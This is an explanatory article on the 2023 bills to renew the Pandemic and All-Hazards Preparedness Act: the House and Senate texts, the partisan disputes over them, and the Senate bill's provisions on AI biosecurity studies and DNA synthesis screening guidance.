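# The 2023 PAHPA reauthorization bills and their AI biosecurity provisions

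## The preparedness law that came up for renewal in 2023

The 2023 PAHPA reauthorization bills were three proposals in the US Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the main federal law on preparing for health emergencies, including epidemics, bioterrorism, and hurricanes. Many of its provisions were due to expire on September 30, 2023. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421, and the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) advanced a broader bill, S. 2333. The best-known AI provision of that year, on assessing AI-enabled biological threats, is in section 407 of the Senate bill. People often attribute it to H.R. 4420, but the introduced text of that bill does not mention AI.

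A reauthorization renews expiring programs and powers, usually for five years, and often changes them too. PAHPA is mostly a set of amendments to an older law, the Public Health Service Act, so bills to renew it read like lists of edits. For example, Section 101 of H.R. 4421, as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), would have turned a one-time duty into a recurring one by replacing "In 2022, the" with "The" in a sentence about a public health workforce plan.

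### What Congress built in 2006

Congress passed three preparedness laws between 2000 and 2004. The first authorized grants to state health departments. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the next two added hospital grants, wrote a drug stockpile into statute and created a program to buy biodefense drugs. Hurricane Katrina then exposed poor coordination in the federal response. Investigators found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had deployed teams from the National Disaster Medical System, a federal reserve of medical responders, without the knowledge of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, a 2007 report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives this failure and the spread of a new avian flu as the background to PAHPA. President George W. Bush signed the act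 on December 19, 2006.

Congress put HHS in charge of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies and moved the disaster medical system back to HHS from the Department of Homeland Security. It also renewed an HHS post that dated from 2002 and renamed it the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. This official is the Secretary's principal adviser on emergencies. ASPR refers both to the official and to the organization the official leads, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response.

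A second problem was commercial, because a company that develops an anthrax treatment has one likely customer, the government, which may never need the product. Under Project BioShield, the 2004 purchasing program, HHS could promise to buy such a product but paid only on delivery, and the program's largest contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, was cancelled. PAHPA therefore created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of ASPR, to support the late and expensive stages of developing medical countermeasures. These are the vaccines, drugs, tests and devices used against outbreaks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The act also let HHS pay BioShield contractors as they reached milestones, and they could keep that money even if they never delivered the product.

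The Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medicines and supplies that HHS can send to states, is older than PAHPA. Its first real emergency was September 11, 2001, when supplies reached New York within seven hours, according to ASPR (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still managed the stockpile in 2007, but ASPR maintains it today.

Outside Washington, PAHPA works mainly through two grant programs. CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness agreements fund state and local health departments, and ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and their partners prepare for a surge of patients. Both programs came from earlier laws. When Congress extended them, it added a state matching requirement and let HHS withhold money from recipients that failed to meet the program's terms.

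PAHPA requires HHS to produce a National Health Security Strategy every four years. Under the *Public Health Service Act*, as it stood in November 2025, the strategy must describe potential health security threats, set out how the country will prepare for them and evaluate progress so far. HHS submits it to Congress with an implementation plan. Lawmakers who want HHS to plan for a new kind of threat can add that requirement to the existing strategy.

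### The renewals of 2013 and 2019

Each renewal reflects the outbreaks that preceded it. The 2013 law came after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which mainly affected children, and Congress added several provisions on children's medical needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). The law also added a title on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its handling of countermeasures, and allowed state and local health workers to be reassigned during an emergency. The 2019 law followed Ebola and Zika and brought several CDC infectious disease programs into the PAHPA package for the first time.

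Congress also used the 2019 renewal to examine genome engineering. Section 605 of the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act of 2019* required HHS to convene a meeting on the technology within a year. Officials and outside experts were to discuss how it could contribute to countermeasures and whether states or other groups could use it to threaten health security. ASPR then had 270 days to report to Congress with recommendations. This is a close precedent for the AI assessment in the 2023 Senate bill because Congress ordered an inquiry into a dual-use technology without imposing rules on its developers.

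Neither renewal met much opposition. The House passed the 2013 version by 370 votes to 28 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, while both chambers passed the 2019 version by voice vote, according to *Reauthorizing PAHPA*, a July 2023 brief by Zinberg and Keyes for the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market policy group. In 2019 the House used suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders generally reserve this procedure for bills they expect to pass easily.

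Congress was late with both renewals, however, and it missed the deadline again in September 2023. The 2006 act authorized appropriations only through fiscal year 2011, and Congress did not renew it until 2013. Major grant authorizations in the 2013 law ended with the fiscal year on September 30, 2018, and the next renewal became law on June 24, 2019.

### Money that expires and powers that expire

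A set of PAHPA provisions with end dates expired, but the act as a whole has no end date, so the common shorthand "PAHPA expired" is misleading. BARDA remained open on October 1, 2023, and the Assistant Secretary kept the job. The expired provisions fall into two groups with very different consequences.

Most of them were authorizations of appropriations. Congress normally funds a program in two steps. One law sets up the program and may permit funding up to a stated sum, and a separate appropriation supplies the money. The appropriation can be well below the authorized sum, as it was for the hospital grants. In 2019 Congress authorized $385 million a year for them through fiscal year 2023. For that last year it appropriated $240 million, according to Zinberg and Keyes.

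The authorization for those grants lapsed on September 30, 2023, as did authorizations of $685 million a year for the state grants and $161.8 million for disease surveillance. Congress still funded both grant programs for fiscal year 2024. It could do so because only House and Senate rules require an authorization to come first, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. A House member can object on the floor to an appropriation that lacks a current authorization, but the House can waive the rule and often has. Once the appropriation is law, the agency can spend the money. Such lapses are routine. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorizations that had expired before 2026 and links 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for that year.

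A lapse still matters because the committees that write health law use renewals to recommend funding levels and redirect agencies, and a stalled bill delays every new instruction in it. For AI and biosecurity, this delay is the most important effect, since the AI assessment was a new instruction with no existing program behind it.

A sunset works differently, because it ends a legal power or a body outright. Under the 2021 text of the U.S. Code, for example, an advisory committee on people with disabilities in disasters "shall terminate on September 30, 2023". Congress had to change that date to keep the committee, because funding alone could not extend it.

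The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) describes seven sunsets of this sort, whose dates Congress has since moved more than once:

- the power of HHS to authorize the temporary reassignment of state, tribal and local health department staff during a declared emergency;
- an exemption that shields certain sensitive BARDA information from requests under the Freedom of Information Act;
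- an antitrust exemption for companies that take part in HHS meetings on developing countermeasures, within the limits of written agreements;
- three advisory committees on the needs of children, of seniors and of people with disabilities in disasters;
- the power of HHS to appoint temporary staff directly to the National Disaster Medical System when it is short of people.

Industry worried most about losing the disclosure and antitrust exemptions. Axios' *Health programs could be stranded by government shutdown* (2023) quoted a lobbyist who expected companies to share less with the government if the exemptions lapsed. The 2019 act made the exemptions last 17 years from PAHPA's enactment in December 2006, so they expired in December 2023, not at the end of September as Axios implied.

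### What had changed since 2019

The 2019 renewal was less than a year old when COVID-19 reached the United States. Masks and ventilators ran short, tests came late, and health departments struggled to track the full outbreak with outdated data systems. HHS used emergency money to build new capabilities during the pandemic, including outbreak forecasting at CDC and supply chain programs at ASPR. By 2023, Congress had to decide whether to renew the old programs and which of these additions to keep. Members disagreed sharply about what had gone wrong.

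Congress had already dealt with much of what a PAHPA renewal normally covers in the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on December 29, 2022 as part of a large year-end spending package. Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, calls it the first set of cross-cutting legislative reforms to preparedness policy since the pandemic began. The act created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, gave some of the new CDC and ASPR programs a basis in law, and tightened oversight of laboratories and of research on dangerous pathogens.

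With some exceptions, though, it left PAHPA's expiry dates unchanged. The committees still had to produce a renewal in 2023, months after Congress had passed many of the reforms that might have given such a bill momentum. Some of those reforms were disputed. Zinberg and Keyes objected that no House committee had considered the 2022 provisions, and argued that the new White House office duplicated much of ASPR's work. They wanted Congress to revisit the matter in the renewal.

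In 2022 the HHS Secretary, Xavier Becerra, raised ASPR from a staff office to an operating division, the same rank as CDC and the FDA, and gave it its present name. HHS completed the change in February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Becerra made the change administratively, and the statute still refers to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. The 2023 bills were thus the first PAHPA renewals to deal with ASPR as an operating division.

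### From subcommittee to signature

A House health bill usually starts in the Energy and Commerce Committee's Health Subcommittee. The subcommittee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend and vote on the bill, and the full committee then holds its own. If the bill passes, the committee orders it reported, which makes it available to the whole House. The HELP Committee does the same job in the Senate. Both full committees approved their PAHPA bills in the week of July 17, 2023 (National Association of Counties, *Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce pass PAHPA reauthorizations*, 2023).

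Committee approval does not guarantee a vote in the full chamber. Party leaders largely control the schedule, and a bill that divides the parties is much harder to move under the fast procedures used to pass PAHPA in 2019. The House and Senate must also pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. In 2023 that meant reconciling two narrow House bills with one broad Senate bill. A bill dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, which for the 2023 bills came at the start of January 2025.

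Leaders can also attach the text of a stalled bill to legislation that has to pass, as they did with the PREVENT Pandemics Act. They usually use annual spending laws or continuing resolutions, which fund the government temporarily. Negotiators can rewrite the text in the process, and committees can replace much of a bill at markup, so one bill number may cover several different texts. The introduced text of H.R. 4420 is only the first version.

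## The House and Senate bills of 2023 and the disputes over them

Rep. Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, led the renewal in the House. The legislation began as a single discussion draft, which the Energy and Commerce Health Subcommittee considered at a hearing on June 13, 2023. On June 30, Hudson introduced two bills instead, H.R. 4420 for CDC's programs and H.R. 4421 for ASPR's. NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, described each as a partial reauthorization.

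### H.R. 4420: the CDC programs

The bill is short, and most of it extends existing programs through fiscal year 2028. The text Hudson introduced, U.S. Congress' *Preparedness and Response Reauthorization Act* (2023), has nine working sections:

- Section 101 raises the authorization for state and local preparedness grants from $685 million to $735 million a year.
- Section 102 raises one authorization for CDC's facilities and capacities from $25 million to $40 million a year and extends another. It also orders a new spending study from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.
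- Section 103 extends the authorization for monitoring and distributing certain medical countermeasures.
- Section 104 adds a year, from 2027 to 2028, to the authorization for controls on dangerous biological agents and toxins.
- Section 105 extends a program on mosquito-borne diseases.
- Section 106 extends support for epidemiology and laboratory capacity.
- Section 107 gives GAO 18 months to review how the government collects and shares public health data in emergencies.
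- Section 201 extends to 2028 the power to reassign state and local health staff temporarily.
- Section 202 extends an authorization for the Epidemic Intelligence Service, CDC's corps of outbreak investigators.

The main new task is in Section 107, which would have had GAO look for duplicate reporting demands on states and hospitals during COVID-19 and compare the government's epidemiological modeling with the work of companies and nonprofits. The idea came from a separate bill by Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025). Section 104 is the closest to biosecurity in the narrow sense because it concerns the program that regulates laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, but it would have changed only a date.

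### H.R. 4421: the ASPR programs

H.R. 4421 contains more new policy and authorizes more money. The introduced text would have raised several authorizations sharply and left the one for hospital grants unchanged (*Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act*, 2023, reproduced on the legislative website Bill Sponsor).

| Program | Authorized for 2023 | Proposed for each year, 2024–2028 |
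|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | $750 million | $965 million |
| BARDA | $611.7 million | $950 million |
| ASPR's work on national security threats | $250 million | $328 million |
| National Disaster Medical System | $57.4 million | $96.9 million |

The bill would also have written ASPR's control of the stockpile into law. The existing text had HHS run it in collaboration with both ASPR and CDC. Stockpile and BARDA contracts could have lasted five years, or an initial ten if the work was complex. The bill would have given BARDA a mandate to develop countermeasures against whole families of viruses with pandemic potential, so that work could start before anyone knew which virus would cause the next outbreak. ASPR would have had a year to write a plan for producing and distributing diagnostic tests in an emergency.

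Another section would have set up an advisory committee of 9 to 15 people for the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, the group of federal agencies that coordinates countermeasure policy. Most members would have been outside experts, including some in manufacturing and distribution. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, objected that this would give industry a role in the group's decisions.

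H.R. 4421 also addressed most of the expiring provisions. It would have extended the disclosure and antitrust exemptions for countermeasure work to October 1, 2028, extended the three advisory committees to the same year, and made the disaster medical system's direct hiring power permanent. The hiring provision came from a bill by Rep. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, and the virus-family program came from one by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both representatives later opposed the package. Democrats objected less to these provisions than to what Republicans had left out.

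### Three meetings in five weeks

The House effort lost its bipartisan backing on June 7, when Rep. Anna Eshoo of California, the Democratic lead on the renewal, took her name off the draft (Axios, 2023). At the hearing on June 13, the subcommittee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, said he regretted that the bill was not bipartisan, and Eshoo asked for a way to return to a bipartisan bill, according to Cruz and Rasouli in *House Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on Public Health Legislation*.

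Neither side had changed its position by the subcommittee markup on July 13. Republicans voted down two amendments from Pallone and one from Rep. Raul Ruiz of California. Pallone accused them of letting the far right of their party dictate the policy, and Hudson told Axios (2023) that Democrats were "playing games". The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said she had spent months trying to get everyone to negotiate and that her priority was to renew the programs on time, according to the House Energy and Commerce Republicans' *Subcommittee Markup Recap* (2023).

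The full committee met on July 19 and approved both bills, along with three related bills on CDC and emergency powers:

| Bill | Subcommittee, July 13 | Full committee, July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4420, CDC preparedness programs | 16–12 | 27–22 |
| H.R. 4421, ASPR preparedness programs | 17–11 | 28–23 |
| H.R. 3813, Senate confirmation of the CDC director | 14–12 | 27–20 |
| H.R. 4381, congressional votes on health emergencies | 14–12 | 28–21 |
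| H.R. 4529, rules for CDC guidance | 14–11 | 25–21 |

Pallone told the meeting that PAHPA had never before come to a full committee vote on a partisan basis. But the committee voted 49 to 0 that day to approve a renewal of opioid treatment programs.

Schrier introduced the Democrats' complete alternative, H.R. 4697, the Protecting PAHPA Act, on July 18 with the backing of all 23 Democrats on the committee. She offered it as an amendment the next day, and the committee rejected it. The bill would have extended the preparedness programs through 2028 and added measures on drug and device shortages and drug recalls, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Protecting PAHPA Act of 2023* (2023). The two sides did agree on some of the core programs. A bill text dated July 18 and posted by House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2023) includes the same $327,991,000 a year for national security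 threats as Hudson's bill.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gives the wrong numbers for the House bills in its account of the markup, listing them as H.R. 4220 and H.R. 4221.

### S. 2333 in the Senate

The HELP Committee took up its own bill, S. 2333, a day later. The bill covered the CDC and ASPR programs in one text. Its four sponsors were Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who chaired the committee; Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, its senior Republican; Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat; and Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican.

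The committee approved it on July 20 by 17 votes to 3. Republicans Rand Paul, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville voted against it, and a fourth Republican, Markwayne Mullin, voted "present". According to AAMC, much of the discussion concerned an amendment by Paul to bar federal funding for gain-of-function research in China. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, for example by making it spread more easily. The committee rejected the amendment.

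Senators from both parties added provisions. One required HHS to carry out GAO's recommendations on the stockpile, and another created a program at the FDA to prepare for emerging pathogens. NACo lists two more amendments, one for a National Academies study of ways to encourage drug development and one requiring manufacturers to warn the FDA when they may not be able to meet increased demand.

Sanders formally reported the bill to the Senate on September 6, which was 24 days before the authorizations lapsed. The reported version of U.S. Congress' *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) replaces the original text with a new one, so the September text is the one the committee sent to the full Senate.

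### Drug shortages and FDA powers

This dispute did most to break up the House negotiations. In mid-2023 hospitals were short of several chemotherapy drugs, and Eshoo said the shortage of children's cancer drugs had sent her "over the top". Democrats wanted the renewal to give the FDA more information and more power. At the June hearing Pallone (2023), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, complained that Republicans had left out five Democratic bills on the supply chain. Their proposals included:

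- making drug companies report more about the suppliers of their ingredients;
- making it easier for the FDA to extend a drug's expiry date during a shortage;
- requiring companies to tell the FDA about unexpected surges in demand;
- requiring device makers to report supply problems.

Democrats also wanted the FDA to be able to order the recall of a dangerous drug.

Republicans said they also wanted to prevent shortages, but in a separate bill. Hudson said that if the committee opened PAHPA to other subjects, "we start taking on extra weight and the boat's gonna sink". He had also kept out items that Republicans wanted, including gain-of-function research and what he called the politicization of CDC guidance. McMorris Rodgers objected to the shortage measures themselves because she was wary of giving the FDA more authority and money. Axios reported that congressional Republicans had come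 out of the pandemic skeptical of the agency.

Eshoo, who had co-sponsored the 2006 act, answered that "it's in the DNA of PAHPA to address gaps in supply". Pallone argued on July 13 that every earlier PAHPA law had included FDA policy. The history supports the Democrats. *Congress prepares to markup pandemic legislation* (DiAngelo, 2023) explains that the 2013 renewal, with its FDA title, let HHS authorize emergency use of unapproved products without first declaring a public health emergency. Hudson's argument that a narrow bill would pass more easily was easier to defend than the claim that FDA policy had never belonged in PAHPA.

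FDA leaders had failed to get some of their requests into the 2022 year-end law and saw PAHPA as a second chance, according to DiAngelo. At the July 19 markup, Rep. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, offered the VALID Act, a long-debated plan to change how the FDA oversees diagnostic tests. She withdrew it after members of both parties spoke for and against it.

The two chambers, as well as the two parties, disagreed over how to address drug shortages. On July 13 the House subcommittee rejected an amendment requiring drug makers to report sustained increases in demand. A week later the Senate HELP Committee adopted a similar requirement in a bill that most of the committee's Republicans supported.

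House Republicans followed up on their promise of a separate bill by releasing a draft on drug shortages soon after the markup, according to BioSpace's *House Republicans Propose Drug Shortage Legislation After Gutting Democrats’ Bill*. On September 14, with the PAHPA deadline 16 days away, the subcommittee held a hearing. Pallone pointed out that three of the bills on the agenda were ones Democrats had offered during the PAHPA debate.

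### CDC's money and accountability

As introduced, H.R. 4420 modestly raised authorization levels for CDC programs. The House Energy and Commerce Committee removed the increase by adopting an amendment from Rep. Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, that kept the existing levels. The amendment passed 26 to 22 on a party-line vote, according to the committee's *Roll Call Vote # 17* (2023). Hudson voted for it, even though it removed an increase in his own bill. The change lowered the ceiling for state preparedness grants by $50 million a year from the introduced text, or $250 million over five years. NACo lists the amendment under H.R. 4421, but the roll call lists it under H.R. 4420, which contains the CDC programs.

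Eshoo said at the markup that the package would lock public health programs into "five years of underfunding". Six days earlier, Pallone had said the bills contained no funding increases. That is wrong relative to the old authorizations, since the introduced bills raised several of them by a third or more, but Pallone may have been comparing the bills with what Congress was already appropriating.

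The parties also disagreed about how much freedom CDC and HHS should have in an emergency. Republicans presented the three related bills as a response to the agencies' conduct during the pandemic, and McMorris Rodgers spoke of "bringing accountability to the CDC". Zinberg and Keyes thought the CDC deserved the scrutiny, and noted that some people saw the renewal as a chance to reform it.

The 2022 law required Senate confirmation of the CDC director starting in January 2025. H.R. 3813 would have applied that rule to anyone appointed on or after June 1, 2023, which would have made Mandy Cohen, President Biden's new director, only an acting director until the Senate voted. Pallone called the bill an attempt to undermine the administration and had his own bill to drop the confirmation requirement altogether. He argued that Biden had needed to install a director immediately during COVID-19.

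Under H.R. 4381, Congress would have voted every six months on whether a declared public health emergency should continue, a decision that belonged to the HHS Secretary. Rep. Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, objected that this gave politicians more say over work best left to experts, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *E&C Committee Republicans Head Home Without Acting on the National Drug Shortage* (2023). H.R. 4529 would have required CDC to involve the public in developing its guidance. NACCHO worried that this would slow guidance in an emergency and weaken its scientific basis.

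Democrats' own plan for CDC was to give it better data. Ruiz's rejected amendment drew on a bill by Rep. Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat, that would have let the agency require health care providers, laboratories and state health departments to report public health information. H.R. 4420 ordered only the GAO review of the subject.

Republicans moved the three accountability measures as separate bills, which was consistent with Hudson's case for a narrow renewal. The committee's activity report lists the provisions of all three as included in H.R. 4421, but the introduced text contains none of them. If they were added to the bill, they made it considerably broader than the one Hudson had defended in June.

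### Vouchers and drug prices

HELP members also disagreed over how to treat drug companies. Cassidy wanted to renew and expand the priority review voucher for countermeasures. A company that wins approval for a countermeasure receives a voucher for faster FDA review of another product, which it can use or sell. Cassidy's plan would have given the company two vouchers, one to keep and one to sell. The plan was in the committee's July discussion draft without bipartisan support, and House negotiators did not expect to include vouchers in their bill, according to DiAngelo.

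Sanders wanted a "reasonable pricing" clause, which would limit what companies could charge for drugs developed with federal money. Supporters of such clauses say that taxpayers who fund a drug's development should not pay more for it than patients abroad. Drug companies and many Republicans reply that price limits would drive firms away from government projects, and countermeasures already have a weak commercial market. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, adopted such a clause in 1989 and dropped it in 1995 after concluding that it discouraged companies from joint research.

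The dispute over pricing was mainly between Sanders and Republicans in the Senate, while the House dispute was about supply. Neither AAMC nor NACo mentions price limits in its account of the Senate HELP Committee markup.

AI does not come up in any of these arguments. Axios (2023) listed the disputes at the July 19 markup as drug shortages, funding, diagnostic tests, the CDC bills and gender-affirming care. AI is also absent from Pallone's prepared statements for the hearing and both markups, and from AAMC's account of the HELP meeting. The AI provisions in S. 2333 seem to have gone through committee without a public dispute.

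## What the 2023 bills said about artificial intelligence

Of the three renewal bills, only S. 2333 had a section on AI. Members of both chambers also introduced separate AI bills that week in July 2023, which may be why people mistakenly attributed AI language to H.R. 4420.

### The House renewal bills

H.R. 4420 does not mention AI. Its closest provision is the GAO review of data and modeling in section 107. The introduced text of H.R. 4421 does not mention AI either. Its closest provision, in the copy on Bill Sponsor, would have added protection against "cybersecurity threats" to one of the goals of the National Health Security Strategy.

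The introduced texts do not fully settle what the bills said about AI, because the Energy and Commerce Committee amended both on July 19. Legilist (2023), a bill-tracking site, lists H.R. 4421 as ordered reported "(Amended)". The public record does not establish whether any amendment mentioned AI, but it seems unlikely because accounts of the markup do not mention it. The committee also had H.R. 4704, a bill devoted to AI and biosecurity that Eshoo had introduced only the day before, but left it off that day's agenda (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 15 Bills*).

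### The separate AI bills of July 2023

Eshoo's cosponsors on H.R. 4704, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, were Republicans Dan Crenshaw of Texas and Marcus Molinaro of New York, and Democrats David Trone of Maryland and Dean Phillips of Minnesota. Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored the Senate version, S. 2399, which has the same operative wording.

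The bill would have added one paragraph to the part of the Public Health Service Act that lists the Assistant Secretary's duties. It would have required the Assistant Secretary to assess whether advances in AI, "such as open-source artificial intelligence models and large language models", could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons, intentionally or not. A large language model is a system trained on huge amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Policy debates often use "open-source" loosely to mean a model that anyone can download and modify, so its developer cannot easily withdraw it or control its use.

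ASPR would also have had to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" on the same question. Under the bill, these "may include" monitoring global catastrophic biological risks and adding a summary of the assessment to the National Health Security Strategy, so both were optional. The summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, wrongly presents the second as a requirement. The bill also set no deadline, provided no funding and required no separate report to Congress, so ASPR could have complied by producing a document that few people outside HHS ever saw.

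Budd and Markey's second bill was more demanding. S. 2346, which Budd led, would have given HHS 180 days to send Congress a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI. U.S. Congress' *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023) lists what the strategy had to contain:

- a framework for preparing for and responding to such misuse;
- the duties and goals of HHS, with metrics for judging success;
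- gaps in public health capabilities, and ways to close them;
- ways to reduce the risks from AI misuse, including at least the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

HHS would have had to consult companies that develop countermeasures and people who understand AI. The bill would also have added the federal responses covered by the strategy to ASPR's coordinating role. H.R. 4704 left open whether AI could help develop such weapons, while S. 2346 called for a plan on the assumption that it could.

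The sponsors argued mainly from precaution. Markey said the government had "fallen behind before" on emerging technologies, and Budd said it "must not be caught flat-footed". Their announcement, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), refers to "increasing warnings" that AI might let people with little technical knowledge design dangerous weapons, but cites no study or incident. Two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists, endorsed the assessment bill, as did two organizations that work on biological threats, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In June, Markey and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan had already asked the head of GAO to assess the harms of generative AI.

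A House sponsor went further in a statement collected by Vote Smart, saying that without safeguards AI "can be used to design new, lethal biological agents" or to bring back historic ones. This was a strong claim to make without evidence in July 2023, but the lack of evidence was less of a problem because the bill's purpose was to have someone find out whether AI posed such risks.

None of the three bills got a hearing of its own before the PAHPA markups. According to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), the last action on H.R. 4704 was its referral to the Health Subcommittee on July 21, two days after the full committee finished with PAHPA.

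### Section 407 of S. 2333

The Office of Senator Markey (2023) described section 407 of the Senate renewal bill as "drawing from" the Markey–Budd assessment bill, S. 2399. However, S. 2399 would have given ASPR a continuing duty, while section 407 called for a single outside study with deadlines and reports to Congress.

HHS would first have had 45 days from enactment to "seek to enter into a contract" with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government. The study was to assess vulnerabilities in health security that could arise from the current or future use or misuse of AI. Its required contents were:

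1. an assessment of the vulnerabilities created by advances in AI, including risks related to developing, enhancing or protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
2. a description of what HHS agencies, and other agencies where relevant, are responsible for and able to do about those vulnerabilities;
3. a summary of federal work already under way;
4. any current or expected gaps in those responsibilities and capabilities;
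5. recommendations for improving the federal effort.

Most of this list is about the government. After the first item, most of a panel's work would have been tracing which office was responsible for what. That fits a preparedness law, since such laws usually address whether agencies know their jobs.

Section 407 named open-source models, "such as large language models". It did not name biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, but its general reference to AI was broad enough to include them. The section did not define AI, although S. 2346 did.

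The National Academies would have had two years from the date of the contract to report to the HELP and Energy and Commerce committees. HHS would then have had a year to tell the same committees what it had done to monitor and mitigate the risks described in the study. This was the strongest requirement in section 407, because HHS would have had to account for its response even if it rejected the recommendations. The section authorized no money of its own, while section 404, on biocontainment laboratories, authorized $52 million a year.

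The September document contains both the introduced bill and the committee's substitute, and section 407 is worded identically in the two versions. The AI study was therefore in the bill when Casey introduced it on July 18, the day Markey and Budd announced theirs, rather than being added at the July 20 markup. The senators must have settled the language before either bill was public.

### The timetable if the bill had passed

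Suppose each measure had become law on October 1, 2023, the day after the main PAHPA authorizations lapsed, and HHS had signed the National Academies contract on the 45th day. The latest dates would have been:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| HHS seeks the contract (section 407) | 45 days from enactment | November 15, 2023 |
| HHS submits its AI strategy (S. 2346) | 180 days from enactment | March 29, 2024 |
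| HHS updates its gene synthesis guidance (section 405) | 1 year from enactment | October 1, 2024 |
| National Academies report (section 407) | 2 years from the contract | November 15, 2025 |
| HHS reports on its actions (section 407) | 1 year from the National Academies report | November 15, 2026 |

The section 407 dates could have slipped, because HHS only had to seek a contract within 45 days and the two-year period began once a contract was in place. Even on schedule, Congress would have waited more than three years for the HHS report, and the language models that prompted the section in mid-2023 would have been several generations old by then.

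### Section 405 and the screening of synthetic DNA

Section 405 does not mention AI, but it may have mattered more in practice for AI-enabled biology than section 407. Researchers routinely send DNA sequences to companies that make the DNA to order. Screening these orders means checking the sequence for signs of danger and whether the customer is legitimate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, points out that an AI system that designs a biological sequence produces only information, and someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works. A DNA order is therefore one of the few points at which a third party can stop a dangerous design. But AI may also weaken the screening of these orders. The brief cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, on the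 risk that AI could design sequences of concern that current screening tools would miss.

HHS first issued screening guidance for DNA companies in 2010, and section 405 would have given it a year to bring the guidance up to date. The new version had to cover:

- screening for sequences that may contribute to toxicity or to a pathogen's ability to cause disease;
- checking customers' identity and legitimacy;
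- choosing screening software and keeping records of orders;
- building safeguards into gene synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company.

HHS would also have kept a list of sequences of concern, with a public docket for suggestions. It would have surveyed the companies and equipment on the US market and given technical help to firms that asked for it. The section covered RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as double-stranded DNA, the type named in the old guidance's title. The committee's substitute made only drafting changes.

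The first item matters most for AI because a sequence designed by AI may not closely resemble any known pathogen. Guidance based on what a sequence may do is more likely to catch such a design than guidance based only on resemblance. The list of sequences of concern would have been weaker against new designs, since someone must identify a danger before it can be listed. Section 401 of the bill addressed a related problem by bringing functionally equivalent variants and synthetic versions of regulated pathogens under the existing federal controls, according to Congress's section-by-section summary.

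Section 405 still dealt only with guidance, which companies could have ignored. That week, Markey and Eshoo had proposed the stricter Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required providers to screen orders and barred federally funded buyers from using suppliers that did not comply. The Senate bill included the guidance update but not these requirements. HHS published revised guidance in October 2023 even though the bill had not become law.

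### No duties for AI developers

The bills assigned AI duties only to HHS, ASPR and the National Academies. They did not require AI companies to test models for biological risks, report the results, restrict access or delay releases. HHS would have gained no new power to demand information from developers, and the National Academies would have had to rely on published work and voluntary cooperation. Open-source models were to be studied, but developers would have remained free to publish them.

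The limited scope of the AI provisions was probably one reason they attracted so little opposition. The 2019 renewal had handled genome engineering in much the same way, with a meeting and a report. People who cite the 2023 bills as early AI regulation are overstating what they contained.

### The executive order and the National Academies report

Much of the study went ahead under a different authority. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023, a month after the PAHPA authorizations lapsed. Its biosecurity tasks overlapped heavily with the Senate bill:

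- The Department of Defense had 120 days to contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework for synthetic DNA and RNA, and agencies that fund life science research were then to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it.

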